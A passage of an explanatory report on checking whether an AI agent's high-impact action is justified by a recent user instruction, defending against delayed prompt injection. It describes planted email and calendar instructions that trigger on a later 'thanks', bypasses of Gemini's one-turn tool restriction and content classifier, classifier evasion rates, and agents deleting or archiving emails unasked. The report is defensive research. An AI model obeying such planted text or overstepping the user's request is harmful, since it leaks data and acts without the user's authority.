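# Checking that an AI agent's action comes from the user's recent instruction and not from earlier untrusted content

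## What problem does a turn-boundary check solve?

A turn-boundary freshness check is a safeguard for AI agents that converse with people. Just before an agent takes a high-impact action, the check tests whether a recent, explicit instruction from the user justifies that action or whether the reason for it traces back to text that somebody else wrote. A high-impact action is one that is hard to undo, or that affects money, private data, access rights or other people. The check defends against an attack in which an email or web page plants an instruction and a later, innocent message from the user triggers it.

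An agent here is a large language model (LLM) connected to software that can act. Some of the text the model produces is a tool call, a structured request that the surrounding program carries out, such as to search a mailbox or create a calendar entry. Google's Gemini assistants work this way. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an architecture in which one central model breaks the user's request into tasks and hands each to a specialised sub-agent for Gmail, Calendar, Drive or the devices in a home. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does before the next user message. The turn boundary is the point at which that next message arrives and the agent begins to respond to it.

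The model keeps no memory of the conversation from one turn to the next. The program around it stores a transcript and resends it with each new message, up to a maximum length called the context window. This single text contains the user's messages, the standing instructions of the operator (the company that deploys the agent), the agent's replies, and the emails, pages and files it has read. Developers deliberately keep old tool results in it. Schmid's *Combine Built-in Tools and Function Calling in the Gemini Interactions API* demonstrates a feature that preserves these results across turns, so that the agent can answer a follow-up question about a web page without fetching it again.

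Nothing in an LLM's context window reliably separates instructions from data. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that an LLM only predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant hides a line in the CV addressed to the model, and the model approves the applicant. This is indirect prompt injection, in which somebody places an instruction in untrusted data (content that neither the user nor the operator wrote) so that the agent will follow it. An agent that browses the web can do much more harm than giving a slanted answer, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) points out, because it also picks tools and can expose what is in its context. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the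 problem as one of authority, because a web page's author is entitled to decide what the page contains but not to redefine the user's task.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers met this kind of failure decades before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The company's compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write there, and the billing records were lost.

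Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the company and the user, with no way to specify which it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a way to switch between the two, but this soon proved too crude. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. A user who names a file must then also supply the permission.

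An agent that reads email is a deputy in the same position. It has the user's authority over a mailbox and files, and it reads text from strangers. *Silent Egress* (2026) identifies one difference from the classical case, which is that the doubt is about what the user meant rather than whom the deputy serves. David C thinks the difference goes deeper. He calls LLMs "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fully fix this, so he advises designers to put most of their effort into safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do. A check between a proposed tool call and its execution follows that advice, as long as the check does not depend on a model's reading of hostile text.

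### A restriction that lasted one turn

In November 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested Google's assistant Bard, later renamed Gemini. He published his findings in 2024 in *Google Gemini*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. The assistant could call extensions for flights, hotels, YouTube and, most sensitively, Workspace, which gave it access to the user's emails and documents. When Rehberger gave it content with planted instructions, it called several of the harmless extensions at once but never Workspace. He inferred that Google had foreseen the danger and withheld sensitive tools in any turn where untrusted data arrived.

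He then wrote an email whose planted text referred to the user's next request instead of the current one, and had the assistant retrieve it. Nothing untoward happened in the first turn, but in the second the assistant called the Workspace extension, although the user hadn't asked it to, and copied the contents of a private document into the chat. Rehberger judged the harm limited at the time because Google had already closed a route by which such data could have left the conversation. He warned that an extension able to write or send would change that. Google confirmed that it was tracking the problem.

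By late 2024 Gemini had a long-term memory that kept facts about the user from one conversation to the next. The restriction appeared to cover the memory tool too, but Rehberger got past it in the same way, as he reported in *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* (2025). The user asked for a summary of a document. The summary brought the planted condition into the conversation and ended with a harmless question. When the user gave a one-word answer, the assistant saved invented facts about them. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. The interface showed a notice whenever the memory changed, so an attentive user could have noticed the false entry.

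Nassi and his co-authors applied the technique, previously used with documents, to smart-home devices. They planted text in the title of a calendar invitation. The user asked the assistant about upcoming events, then thanked it, and the assistant switched on the boiler or opened the windows. Google's design let only the central model start sub-agents and kept each sub-agent's context private, but the calendar sub-agent still had to pass its output, including the planted text, to the central model. Nassi and his colleagues ran these experiments on their own accounts and told Google in February 2025. Google replied that it had since added several defences, including more user confirmations for sensitive actions.

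According to *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), from the security company SafeBreach, Google later blocked delayed instructions specifically, SafeBreach's researchers found a way around the block, and Google confirmed in November 2025 that a better content classifier had stopped the attacks they reported. Other products may well go through similar rounds of fixes and bypasses. In the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, *Your Agent Works for Me Now*, Rehberger complains that new and more powerful systems keep bringing back known classes of vulnerability, even where simple fixes exist.

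### Why one turn is too short

The restriction Rehberger found applied only from the arrival of untrusted data until the next user message. The data stayed in the context, however, and the model processed it again with every later message. An attacker can therefore write a delayed instruction, one that stays inactive until a later event, often an ordinary user message. When the instruction takes effect, no new untrusted data has arrived, so the restriction does not apply, and the action seems to respond to the user's latest message. MITRE's *Delay Execution of LLM Instructions*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists delay as a way to bypass controls that cover a single turn.

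The apparent origin of planted text can also change. In the memory demonstration, the text reappeared in the assistant's summary, where it looked like something the assistant had written. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect in a model trained to ignore instructions in retrieved data. The model resisted instructions meant for immediate execution but carried out roughly one in eight of the delayed ones, always in the later turn, when the text had become part of the trusted conversation history.

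One fix is to extend the restriction to the whole conversation, but then an assistant that had read one email could send nothing until the user started a new conversation, which would defeat the purpose of having it read email. In 2025, Rehberger proposed a milder rule that would require the user to confirm every sensitive tool call once untrusted data is in the context. This would close the gap in principle, but a mail assistant's context almost always contains untrusted data, so the user would have to confirm nearly every sensitive action, including those they had just explicitly requested. A turn-boundary check aims to remove the confirmations for actions the user has just requested and keep the others.

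Szczepaniak and colleagues argue instead that a defence has to act when the content comes in, and they built a detector that scans it for delayed instructions phrased as conditionals. This screening takes few resources and is worth having, though they say the detector is not hardened against attackers who adapt to it. It also misses emails whose harmful part is an ordinary-looking address with no instruction attached. A check on the action can still catch these because it examines what the agent is about to do.

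### What the check has to establish

The check has three parts. It first has to find the justification, which is the instruction or approval that is supposed to authorise the action. Text in an email cannot be a justification, however official it sounds, because the email's author has no authority over the agent.

It then tests the justification for freshness and coverage. A justification is fresh if it is recent enough, the user has not withdrawn it, and the user gave it for the present circumstances. It covers an action if it extends to that exact action, target and effect. For example, a request to summarise a contract is fresh a second after the user types it, but it does not cover sending the contract to anyone.

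The remaining part is to trace the action's provenance, the record of which sources the action, or a value inside it, came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) treats indirect prompt injection as a problem of tracking whether malicious content influenced a later tool call, a value in it, a change to memory or some other outside effect. The new user message does not settle this, because the old content is still untrusted.

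Neither check can replace the other. Suppose a user tells the agent on Monday to send a draft to the board when it is finished, then on Tuesday says to hold off. If the agent sends it on Wednesday, the action passes a provenance check because every word came from the user, but it is still wrong because the user has withdrawn the instruction. The second of the three cases used in the rest of this report shows the opposite failure, in which a sound instruction contains a bad value.

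In turn 1, the user asks the agent to summarize an email that contains a delayed instruction. In turn 2, the user says "thanks", and the agent proposes to send out a private file. A correct check blocks this action even though it comes right after a user message, because the only recent user message requests nothing and the proposal traces back to the email.

Suppose that in turn 2 the user asks the agent to send a report to Dana, and the agent takes Dana's address from an email it read in turn 1. The user's instruction is real, recent and explicit, and the email need not contain any instruction. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, give a close parallel. On Monday an agent retrieves a supplier's invoice that contains an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay. The agent follows the user's plan exactly, but the money goes to the wrong account. A correct check should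 therefore accept the decision to send the report but verify the address. If the user's own contacts list that address under Dana's name, the agent can send the report. Otherwise the check should escalate, which means pausing the action and asking a person to decide, showing them the full address and where it came from. The user may then endorse the address, which means choosing to treat it as trusted for this one purpose. The check should not refuse outright, because Girrens and Wang found that strict rules against untrusted values also stop many legitimate tasks, since much ordinary work depends on details that other people send.

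An agent may ask a question, receive the answer "yes", and treat it as approval of a high-impact action. A correct check has to read the answer together with the question, because "yes" has no content on its own. The answer can be valid approval if the question named the action, its target and its effect in terms the user could see and understand. In Rehberger's memory demonstration, the question offered more information about the document's subject, but the agent used the "yes" to rewrite what it stored about the user. The check should block that change because the user's answer didn't cover it. It should also trace where the question came from, because planted text had shaped the question too, and a question that began in someone else's document is poor evidence of what the user wants.

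## How often do planted instructions fire in a later turn?

Rehberger's demonstrations show that a delayed instruction can work, but they don't measure how often. The best measurement so far comes from a September 2026 study by Szczepaniak and colleagues, who tested seven models. On average, 16.5% of delayed instructions led to a harmful tool call, compared with 2.4% of instructions with the same goal that called for immediate action. The rate for delayed instructions ranged from 2% to 34% across models, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent.

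### An earlier estimate of the risk

Before this study, the fullest assessment came from Nassi and colleagues, who published their attacks on Gemini in August 2025. They adapted a method from the standard ISO/SAE 21434 that carmakers use to rate cyber threats. Each scenario is scored for impact and likelihood, and a matrix combines the two scores into a level of risk. Impact is the worst of four ratings, for financial loss, disruption, safety and privacy, so an attack that costs no money can still rate as critical if it exposes the user's emails. Likelihood is the average of six ratings. Four cover what the attacker needs (equipment, expertise, knowledge and preparation time), and the other two cover how often an opportunity arises and how much the user has to do.

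The 14 scenarios included spam, deleting calendar events, locating the user and streaming video of them over Zoom. In most, the planted text was set to trigger when the user thanked the assistant. The paper rates 13 of the 14 as "very likely", because an attacker with ordinary computing skills needs only a laptop, the victim's email address and less than a day to prepare. It rates four as critical (video streaming, opening the windows, stealing emails and a worm that spreads between mailboxes), two as very high and four as high. That puts ten of the 14, or 71%, at high or above. The paper gives 73%, apparently because its table lists video streaming twice.

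These ratings reflect how easily someone could mount an attack, not how often it would succeed, and the paper reports no success rates. For phishing, disinformation and the worm, Nassi and his colleagues relied on related demonstrations instead of running their own test. They then rated the risks again, assuming Google had added a set of safeguards. They judged that an attacker would then need expert knowledge, a cluster of processors and months of work, which lowered every risk to medium or below. They didn't test the safeguards, so this second rating is also a judgement.

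Google asked for 90 days to prepare fixes. The added confirmations cover risky operations that involve Workspace data, several applications or connected devices. Google also began redacting suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out planted instructions. It re-ran the original attacks with many variations and reported that the defences held, but gave no figures. SafeBreach's later bypass suggests the protection was incomplete. In August 2026, delayed instructions still succeeded in half of the 30 trials that Szczepaniak and colleagues ran against Google Assistant.

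### The matched-pair experiment

To count harmful actions, the researchers needed agents with working tools and a reliable record of what those agents did, so they used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). This benchmark simulates a bank, a travel agency, the messaging service Slack, and a workspace with email and files. Each simulation has a state, such as the contents of an inbox, and tools that read or change it. The benchmark originally had 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing each task with every goal in the same simulation gave 629 test cases. By 2026 there were more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

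The planted text appears where a stranger could have written it, such as in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks the state to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Some other benchmarks use an LLM to judge this, but text that can mislead the agent might also mislead the judge.

A standard AgentDojo task has only one user instruction, so Szczepaniak and colleagues ran their tasks over two turns. They built 896 matched pairs of planted instructions. The two versions in each pair share a goal, document and environment, but one tells the agent to act at once and the other makes the action conditional on something the user does later. In turn 1, the agent carries out a harmless request and reads the document. In turn 2, the user sends a message that meets the delayed version's condition. The immediate version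 gets the same second message, so the delayed one has no extra chance to succeed.

The researchers counted a success when the model made a call with valid arguments to a tool that matched the attacker's goal, such as the bank's transfer tool when the goal was fraud. This is looser than AgentDojo's test because it doesn't require the money to reach the attacker's account. In the control group, which got the immediate version, no model made a harmful call in turn 2, so the successes weren't calls the models would have made anyway.

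| Model | Immediate instruction | Delayed instruction | Delayed, triggered by a closing such as "thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 40.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

Conversational closings were the most effective triggers. Averaged over the seven models, planted instructions that waited for a closing succeeded about 27% of the time, compared with about 11% for those that waited for the user to mention a task and about 2% for those tied to what the paper calls meta references. Waiting for the user to say thank you is therefore close to the attacker's best option, and by then the user has probably stopped paying attention.

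Most models did nothing harmful until the trigger arrived. The exception was the small Llama model, which acted when it first read the planted text nearly as often as it did after the trigger. Grok-4.20 carried out instructions from all nine categories of attacker goal, including fraud and mass phishing. The Qwen models complied almost only when the goal was to add an outsider to a Slack workspace or channel, and they often identified the planted text as phishing.

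Szczepaniak and his co-authors conclude that delayed instructions are most dangerous for capable models that otherwise resist injection. Grok-4.20 and the larger Llama fit this pattern, but the Qwen models also refused every immediate instruction and carried out only 2% of the delayed ones. A model's resistance to immediate instructions therefore doesn't predict how it will handle delayed ones.

The models are also old, with six of the seven dating from 2024 or 2025, and the researchers ran the four open ones in compressed form. All seven had a one-line system prompt, whereas a commercial agent usually has detailed standing instructions. No episode lasted longer than two turns, so the study doesn't show whether a planted instruction survives when the program shortens or summarises the history of a long conversation. The percentages don't estimate how often users meet such attacks, because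 in every trial the agent had read the planted text and the user had sent the trigger.

### Trials on nine products

The researchers also tested eight commercial coding agents and Google Assistant. For the coding agents, they planted text in the introductory file of a repository they controlled. The user asked the agent to download and read the repository, then sent a harmless follow-up containing the trigger. An attack counted as successful if data that the researchers had left for the agent to find reached a server they controlled. Delayed instructions succeeded in 43% to 83% of trials, depending on the product, and immediate ones in at most 3%.

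Each product had only 30 trials of each kind, so 3% means one success. For the product with the lowest rate, 43%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 61%. Most of the products' rates are too close to rank, but the gap between delayed and immediate instructions is much too large to be due to chance. The researchers used one style of immediate instruction and acknowledge that a stronger one might narrow the gap.

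Many of the products ran on small or fast models, so the results may not hold for the larger models that the same products offer. OpenAI's Codex used a mini model at low reasoning effort, Google's Gemini CLI used a Flash-Lite model, and Anthropic's Claude Code used Haiku 4.5. Two of the nine products, Amazon Kiro and Qwen Code, ran on the same model, so their results are not fully independent. The researchers were still notifying vendors when they published, and they have withheld the dataset and attack details until they finish, which makes the product results hard for others to check for now.

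### Why injection classifiers missed them

Many developers screen what an agent reads with a classifier, a program that scores how likely each text is to contain an injection. The operator sets a threshold and blocks anything that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless text. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested three classifiers: Meta's Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and PIShield.

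Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard and PIShield were all trained on overt commands to act immediately, not on delayed instructions. Even so, Prompt Guard 2 usually scored a document with a delayed instruction higher than a harmless one. Most of those scores fell below its default threshold, so it flagged only 16.5% of the delayed instructions. When the researchers lowered the threshold until Prompt Guard 2 flagged 1% of harmless documents, it caught 52.7% of the delayed instructions. At the same false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 40.5% and PIShield 13.4%.

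Retraining the classifiers fixed much of this. The researchers trained them on thousands of delayed instructions, generated by combining sentence patterns, triggers and goals. An agent running Llama-3.3-70B carried out 34.3% of delayed instructions with no defence, 22.7% with the original Prompt Guard 2, and 7.5% with the retrained version. Retraining PIGuard lowered the rate from 31.7% to 8.1%. Only the training data had changed, so the original classifiers' weakness was mostly a gap in that data.

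The researchers' own detector, DeFuse, reached 3.0% with a false-positive limit of 5%. It slides a 15-word window along the text, scores each position and keeps the highest score. This method suits delayed instructions because a condition followed by a command makes a distinctive phrase, even inside a long email. DeFuse takes about a millisecond per document on a laptop, while the other three detectors take 31 to 139 milliseconds.

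The 3.0% depends heavily on the threshold. At a 5% false-positive rate, an assistant would wrongly flag one in 20 harmless tool results on average. Aiming for 1% instead required a much stricter threshold, because DeFuse's scores bunched tightly at the top, and 25.8% of the attacks got through. Long documents also cause more false alarms, because each window can trigger one. If each window has a false-positive rate of *p*, a document with *N* windows has a rate of 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At 1% per window, a 2,000-word document with 402 windows has a 98% chance of being wrongly flagged. With a threshold calibrated on emails, DeFuse flagged 84% of harmless government reports.

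The detector results also come from a replay. The researchers recorded what the undefended agent read and worked out which attacks each detector would have stopped. This fairly counts blocked attacks, but it can't show whether the agent could still finish its work without the flagged documents. DeFuse caught 88% of delayed instructions built from sentence patterns, triggers and harmful commands whose wording it had not seen in training. But those instructions came from the same kind of generator as the training examples and pursued the same kinds of goal, and nobody tested DeFuse against an attacker who rewords the condition to avoid detection. An attacker who knows about the detector would surely try this, so the 3.0% figure is best read as a result against attackers who don't adapt.

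SecAlign, which trains the agent itself and produced the hardened model from the previous section, stopped every immediate instruction but let through 11.8% of the delayed ones. Further training on delayed examples lowered this only to 9.6%. The retrained classifiers did slightly better on delayed instructions but missed 8% to 13% of the immediate ones, so Szczepaniak and his co-authors recommend using both defenses.

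### Detecting at reading or checking at action

The researchers conclude from these results that a defence must act when the agent reads the content, before the planted text becomes part of the trusted conversation history. Screening at that point also covers harm done without a high-impact action. In two of the scenarios that Nassi and colleagues rated, the assistant only showed the user spam or insults, and a check that runs only before high-impact tool calls would not examine those replies.

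The main argument for waiting is that a document often looks harmless until the agent acts on it. In an example from *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile a shop's refunds. In the normal run, the agent issues two refunds and notes that a third order has already had one. In the attacked run, a tool result contains a false report that this earlier refund failed. The agent checks the order, the amount and the payee against genuine records, finds that they match, and pays out another $3,612.59. A detector that looks for conditional commands would miss this attack, because the planted text contains only a false claim.

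Liu and his co-authors built a benchmark of 3,112 pending actions from runs of Claude Code and Codex, half of the runs attacked and half clean. Their auditor, an LLM that follows a fixed procedure, splits each action into parts, such as the operation, the amount and the recipient. For each part, it identifies what supplied the value and what led the agent to choose it. It blocks the action if untrusted data changed it in a way the user's task doesn't justify. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the underlying model, the auditor caught 86% of the harmful actions and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. With GPT-5.5, it caught 89% on one agent's runs but only 68% on the other's, and it wrongly blocked more actions on both. Simply blocking every action influenced by a source an attacker could reach would have stopped 84% to 100% of legitimate actions.

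The auditor reads text that an attacker may have written, but the researchers tested no attacks aimed at the auditor itself. They replayed recorded runs instead of intervening in live ones, and they describe this kind of review as "not a complete defense". Their attacks also happen within a single task and don't wait for a new user message, so the 86% figure may not apply to delayed instructions.

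Szczepaniak and colleagues didn't test any checks at action time. They compared input classifiers with model training, and their argument for intervening when the agent reads the content rests on the failure of SecAlign, a training method, not an independent check on the model's actions. One of them, Ben Nassi, had recommended action-time measures in the 2025 paper, including asking the user to confirm operations that involve external data and comparing what the agent would do with and without that data. That paper rated those measures but didn't test them either.

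According to the 2026 paper, a defence that looks for actions outside the user's request may miss a delayed instruction that triggers the same type of call the user has just asked for. This objection applies to a turn-boundary check. If the user requests one payment and the agent makes two, the check has to detect that the request covered only the first. But when the user says only "thanks", they have requested nothing, so any transfer or outgoing file is plainly unjustified unless an earlier instruction still covers it. Closings like this were also the most effective triggers in the experiment. The attacks most likely to succeed against an undefended agent should therefore be among the easiest for a turn-boundary check to stop, although neither study tested this directly.

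The two defences can work together. A detector like DeFuse uses little enough compute to run on every document, but its false alarms interrupt ordinary reading. An LLM auditor is slower and uses more compute per decision, but it only has to run when the agent is about to take a consequential action. A sensible design would run the detector on everything, at a threshold that rarely blocks harmless text, and rely on the auditor to stop harmful actions caused by the planted instructions that get through.

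## What counts as a recent, explicit instruction?

An auditor that runs before a high-impact action must test the user's message for three properties separately, because a message can have any of them without the others. The message is recent if little has happened since the user sent it. It is explicit if the request is in the user's own words, not supplied by the agent or someone else's text. It must also cover the proposed action, including its target and effect.

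| What the user said | What the agent proposes | Recent | Explicit | Covers the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks", just now | Sending out a private file | Yes | No | No |
| "Summarise this contract", just now | Sending the contract to a supplier | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Dana still hasn't had the report", just now | Sending Dana the report | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Book me on the 9:40 to Leeds", before the meeting there fell through | Booking that train | No | Yes | Yes |
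| "Tidy up my old files", a year ago | Deleting last week's tax return | No | Yes | No |
| "Dana ought to see the report some day", last spring | Sending Dana the report | No | No | Yes |

The remarks about Dana identify the action precisely but don't make clear whether the user wants the agent to take it. Many people would take the recent remark as a hint and send the report.

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured how far models and people accept such inferences. It has 156 short scenarios, most of them in matched pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent proposes to move a meeting to 3 pm. The user has asked for that in the first version, but in the second has only asked the agent to report any clashes in the next day's calendar. All ten models chose to act less often when the user hadn't asked for the action, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Among the three computer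 science students who labelled the scenarios, votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%, and in 8 of the 12 scenarios where nobody had requested the action, most of the students would still have let the agent act. Three students can't represent users in general, but their votes suggest that a check that requires explicit requests will sometimes stop actions that users would have welcomed.

On 48 of the scenarios, every model stopped to ask the user less often when it had tools to use than when it judged a proposed action. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Three of the models were also tested on cases that a written policy settled, and they decided correctly at least 97% of the time. These cases were simple and synthetic, but the result favours giving the checker written criteria over relying on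 the agent's own judgment of what the user wants.

An instruction has to cover the details of a call as well as its type. Li (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, criticises permission prompts that let a user approve a whole tool. A user who approves a file-reading tool so the agent can read source code has also approved it for reading login credentials. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes a checker that requires support for each argument, or value, in a call. The support can come from the user's request, from earlier steps that the checker allowed and logged, or from a safe default. If an argument has none, the checker rejects the call before it has any outside effect. In the recipient case, Dana's address would need its own support.

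### Turns, clock time and changed circumstances

Security engineers have long had to tell fresh messages from old ones, because an attacker can record a valid message and send it again. A common defence is a nonce, a random number used only once. One computer sends the number and the other must include it in a protected reply, so a recording of an earlier reply fails. In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder used nonces in a protocol for distributing encryption keys. Three years later Dorothy Denning and Giovanni Sacco showed that one party in the protocol still couldn't tell a new key from an old one, and proposed adding timestamps.

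An agent's developer can use the same idea for approvals by giving each approval question its own identifier and letting the user's answer authorise only the action in that question, once. This prevents the agent from reusing an old "yes", but it doesn't limit how long the question may wait for an answer.

OpenID Connect, a widely used standard for signing in to one site through another, lets a site set a maximum age in seconds for the user's last login. If the login is older, the user has to sign in again. A bank can use this before a large transfer, but a recent login only shows who is at the keyboard, not which transfer they want.

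Browsers let a web page do certain things, such as open a new window, only within a few seconds of a click or key press, and opening the window uses up the permission. This stops pages from opening windows unprompted. But the user may have clicked on something else entirely, so the click shows that the user acted recently, not that they asked for the window. The restriction that Rehberger found in Bard had the same weakness, since any new user message, even "thanks", made the sensitive tools available again.

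A turn-boundary check can measure recency by counting turns or by clock time. Turns are easy to count, and an attacker who can only write emails can't add one. But the count rises by only one when a user returns after a weekend. Clock time reflects the gap, though no single time limit suits every request. An order to buy shares may be out of date after five minutes, while a request to file a form by the end of the month is still valid after two weeks.

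Whether an instruction still counts as recent depends mainly on whether the circumstances behind it have changed. A price may have risen, a meeting may have moved, or the recipient may have left the company. A check can test for such changes only if it has a record of which facts the instruction depended on. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) offers a simpler approach for agents on mobile phones, making permissions as short-lived and specific as the task. This works well for a task with a clear end, such as booking a table, but less well for a long conversation that changes subject. The number of turns or minutes since the instruction is therefore best used to decide when to check whether anything relevant has changed.

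A spoken instruction can also be too recent to act on. A voice agent starts preparing its reply before the software has confirmed that the user has finished speaking, so it may act on the first half of a sentence. Deepgram's *Hold a function call until the user’s turn is confirmed* describes a setting for function calls with irreversible effects, such as booking an appointment. The system holds the call until it has confirmed the end of the turn, and discards it if the user keeps talking. The setting is off by default, so developers have to turn it on for each function.

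The evidence on how agents handle elapsed time is discouraging for designers who would let the model judge how old an instruction is. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, built conversations for 76 scenarios, from archives that hardly change to stock markets that change within seconds. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result or by calling the tool again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question, and asked at least five people which response they preferred in each version. They tested 18 models on the 3,016 samples where people had a clear preference.

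The score averages a model's accuracy on the samples where people wanted a new tool call and on those where they didn't, so random guessing scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best model scored just over 55%. With a timestamp on every message, none scored more than 65%, because most models called tools more often whether or not people wanted them to. Stating the elapsed time explicitly barely helped. The Qwen3 models mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of their reasoning traces. Models also made more calls in longer conversations, which suggests they use the number of turns to estimate how much time has passed.

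Cheng and colleagues found that detailed example rules in the prompt helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini but few other models, while further training greatly improved the small open models they tried it on. These models are now old, and the study looked at whether to check a fact again. It didn't test the related question of whether an agent notices that consent is out of date. Still, ordinary code can calculate an instruction's age exactly from timestamps, so a check doesn't need to ask a model for it.

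### Questions, vague requests and other people's words

A request for advice is not an instruction to act. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some messages. She loses nothing important, but the agent has made a decision she had kept for herself. The check has to determine whether the user wanted an answer or an action, and grammar is a poor guide because "Can you send Dana the report?" is a request for action phrased as a question.

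Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions and turned them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies what counts as finishing the job and which actions the user didn't authorise. In one, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent read a forum but not post there. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents took an unauthorised action 19.2% of the time. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. Agents took unauthorised actions more often under ordinary task pressures (23.5% of runs) than in response to malicious text (17.6%). Because the tasks come from known failures, these rates don't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use, but they do show that a check which only looks for attackers would miss many unauthorised actions.

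Vague requests are harder because they leave the agent to decide which actions to take. In one of Pochampally's examples, the user asks the agent to clear generated files out of a downloads folder. Putting a thumbnail image in the Trash is a fair reading of that request, since the user can restore it for 30 days. Permanently deleting it is a much less reasonable reading. Across the benchmark's reversibility pairs, models acted 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the user could not undo the action. A workable rule is that a vague request covers the ordinary, reversible steps that serve it, and that the agent should name any high-impact step and ask first. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. This is only an association, since more careful models may simply ask more often.

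"Do what the email says" is an explicit instruction, but someone else wrote its content. The user has delegated part of the decision to the email, and the check must establish how much. *ToolFence* (2026) allows a limited form of this delegation, in which a request that names a bill's file authorises the agent to read that file. Its checker also receives a label for the source of each value in a call. The label is "user" if the value appears word for word in the user's request, the tool's name if the agent copied it from that tool's output, and "model" if the agent produced it. A "user" label counts as strong support.

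*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tests delegation with pairs of nearly identical emails. In one pair, the user has asked the agent to handle scheduling emails for a workshop and send confirmations if everything is ready. The harmless email invites a confirmation, which the agent should send. The malicious version adds a false claim that somebody has already approved the assistant to act. Both emails mention the assistant, so a search for suspicious words won't distinguish them. The agent's authority to send a confirmation comes from the user's request, and a claim of approval inside an email doesn't extend that authority.

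If the user says "do what the email says" about an email asking for a meeting on Tuesday, the agent can propose that meeting. If the email also asks for a payment or for access to a folder, the user may not have known about those requests when they gave the instruction, so the agent should list them and let the user decide on each. If the user agrees to one, they have endorsed only that part of the email, and only for that purpose. The rest remains untrusted.

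Pasted text causes confusion because it arrives inside the user's own message. A user might paste a supplier's email and ask for a polite reply. The request is the user's, but the email is still untrusted data. ToolFence's labels would not show the difference, because an account number in the pasted email appears word for word in the user's message. The check should look for the user's instruction in the words around the pasted text, and treat commands inside the pasted text as if the agent had opened the email itself. If the user hasn't marked where the pasted text starts and ends, and the action is high-impact, the agent has to ask the user.

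### Old instructions that still hold, and newer ones that change them

A standing instruction such as "Send my timesheet to payroll every Friday" may still be valid a year later, because the user said when it applies. A check that looks only at the last few turns would wrongly reject it. The check should instead confirm that the user gave the instruction as a lasting one and hasn't changed it, and that the present case falls within its terms. Restrictions should last until the user lifts them. If "never email anyone outside the company" expired after a week, the agent would gain a permission that nobody had given it.

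Agents often fail to apply the terms of a standing instruction. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, describe a user who accepts an assistant's offer to turn on video for future calls, but only for calls with Leah. Three of the four agents tested set up video for a call with the user's editor, Priya, although they had the full conversation available. One of the three mentioned the restriction as it did so.

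A later message can also narrow or withdraw part of an earlier instruction. If the agent then discards the whole instruction, the user has to repeat everything. If it keeps the whole instruction, it acts on authority that the user has taken back. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a record that drops only the affected part. Suppose a user is booking flights for two passengers, A and B, with a price limit, and then changes B's date. The flight chosen for B is no longer authorized, but the price limit and everything decided for A still stand. If B's new flight costs more than the limit, the agent asks only whether to raise the limit for B.

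The record is a graph with three kinds of node, which hold what the user has authorised, facts from sources that the developer has declared authoritative, and values or consequences derived from these. An arrow runs from each node to the nodes that depend on it, and every node has a version number. When the user revises or revokes something, or a fact changes, the framework follows the arrows and updates only what depends on the change. For a derived node *v*, it calculates authority in one of three ways:

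- inherited: auth(*v*) = avail(*v*) × *P*(*v*)
- bounded: auth(*v*) = avail(*v*) × *b*(*v*) × *P*(*v*)
- confirmed: auth(*v*) = avail(*v*) × *q*(*v*)

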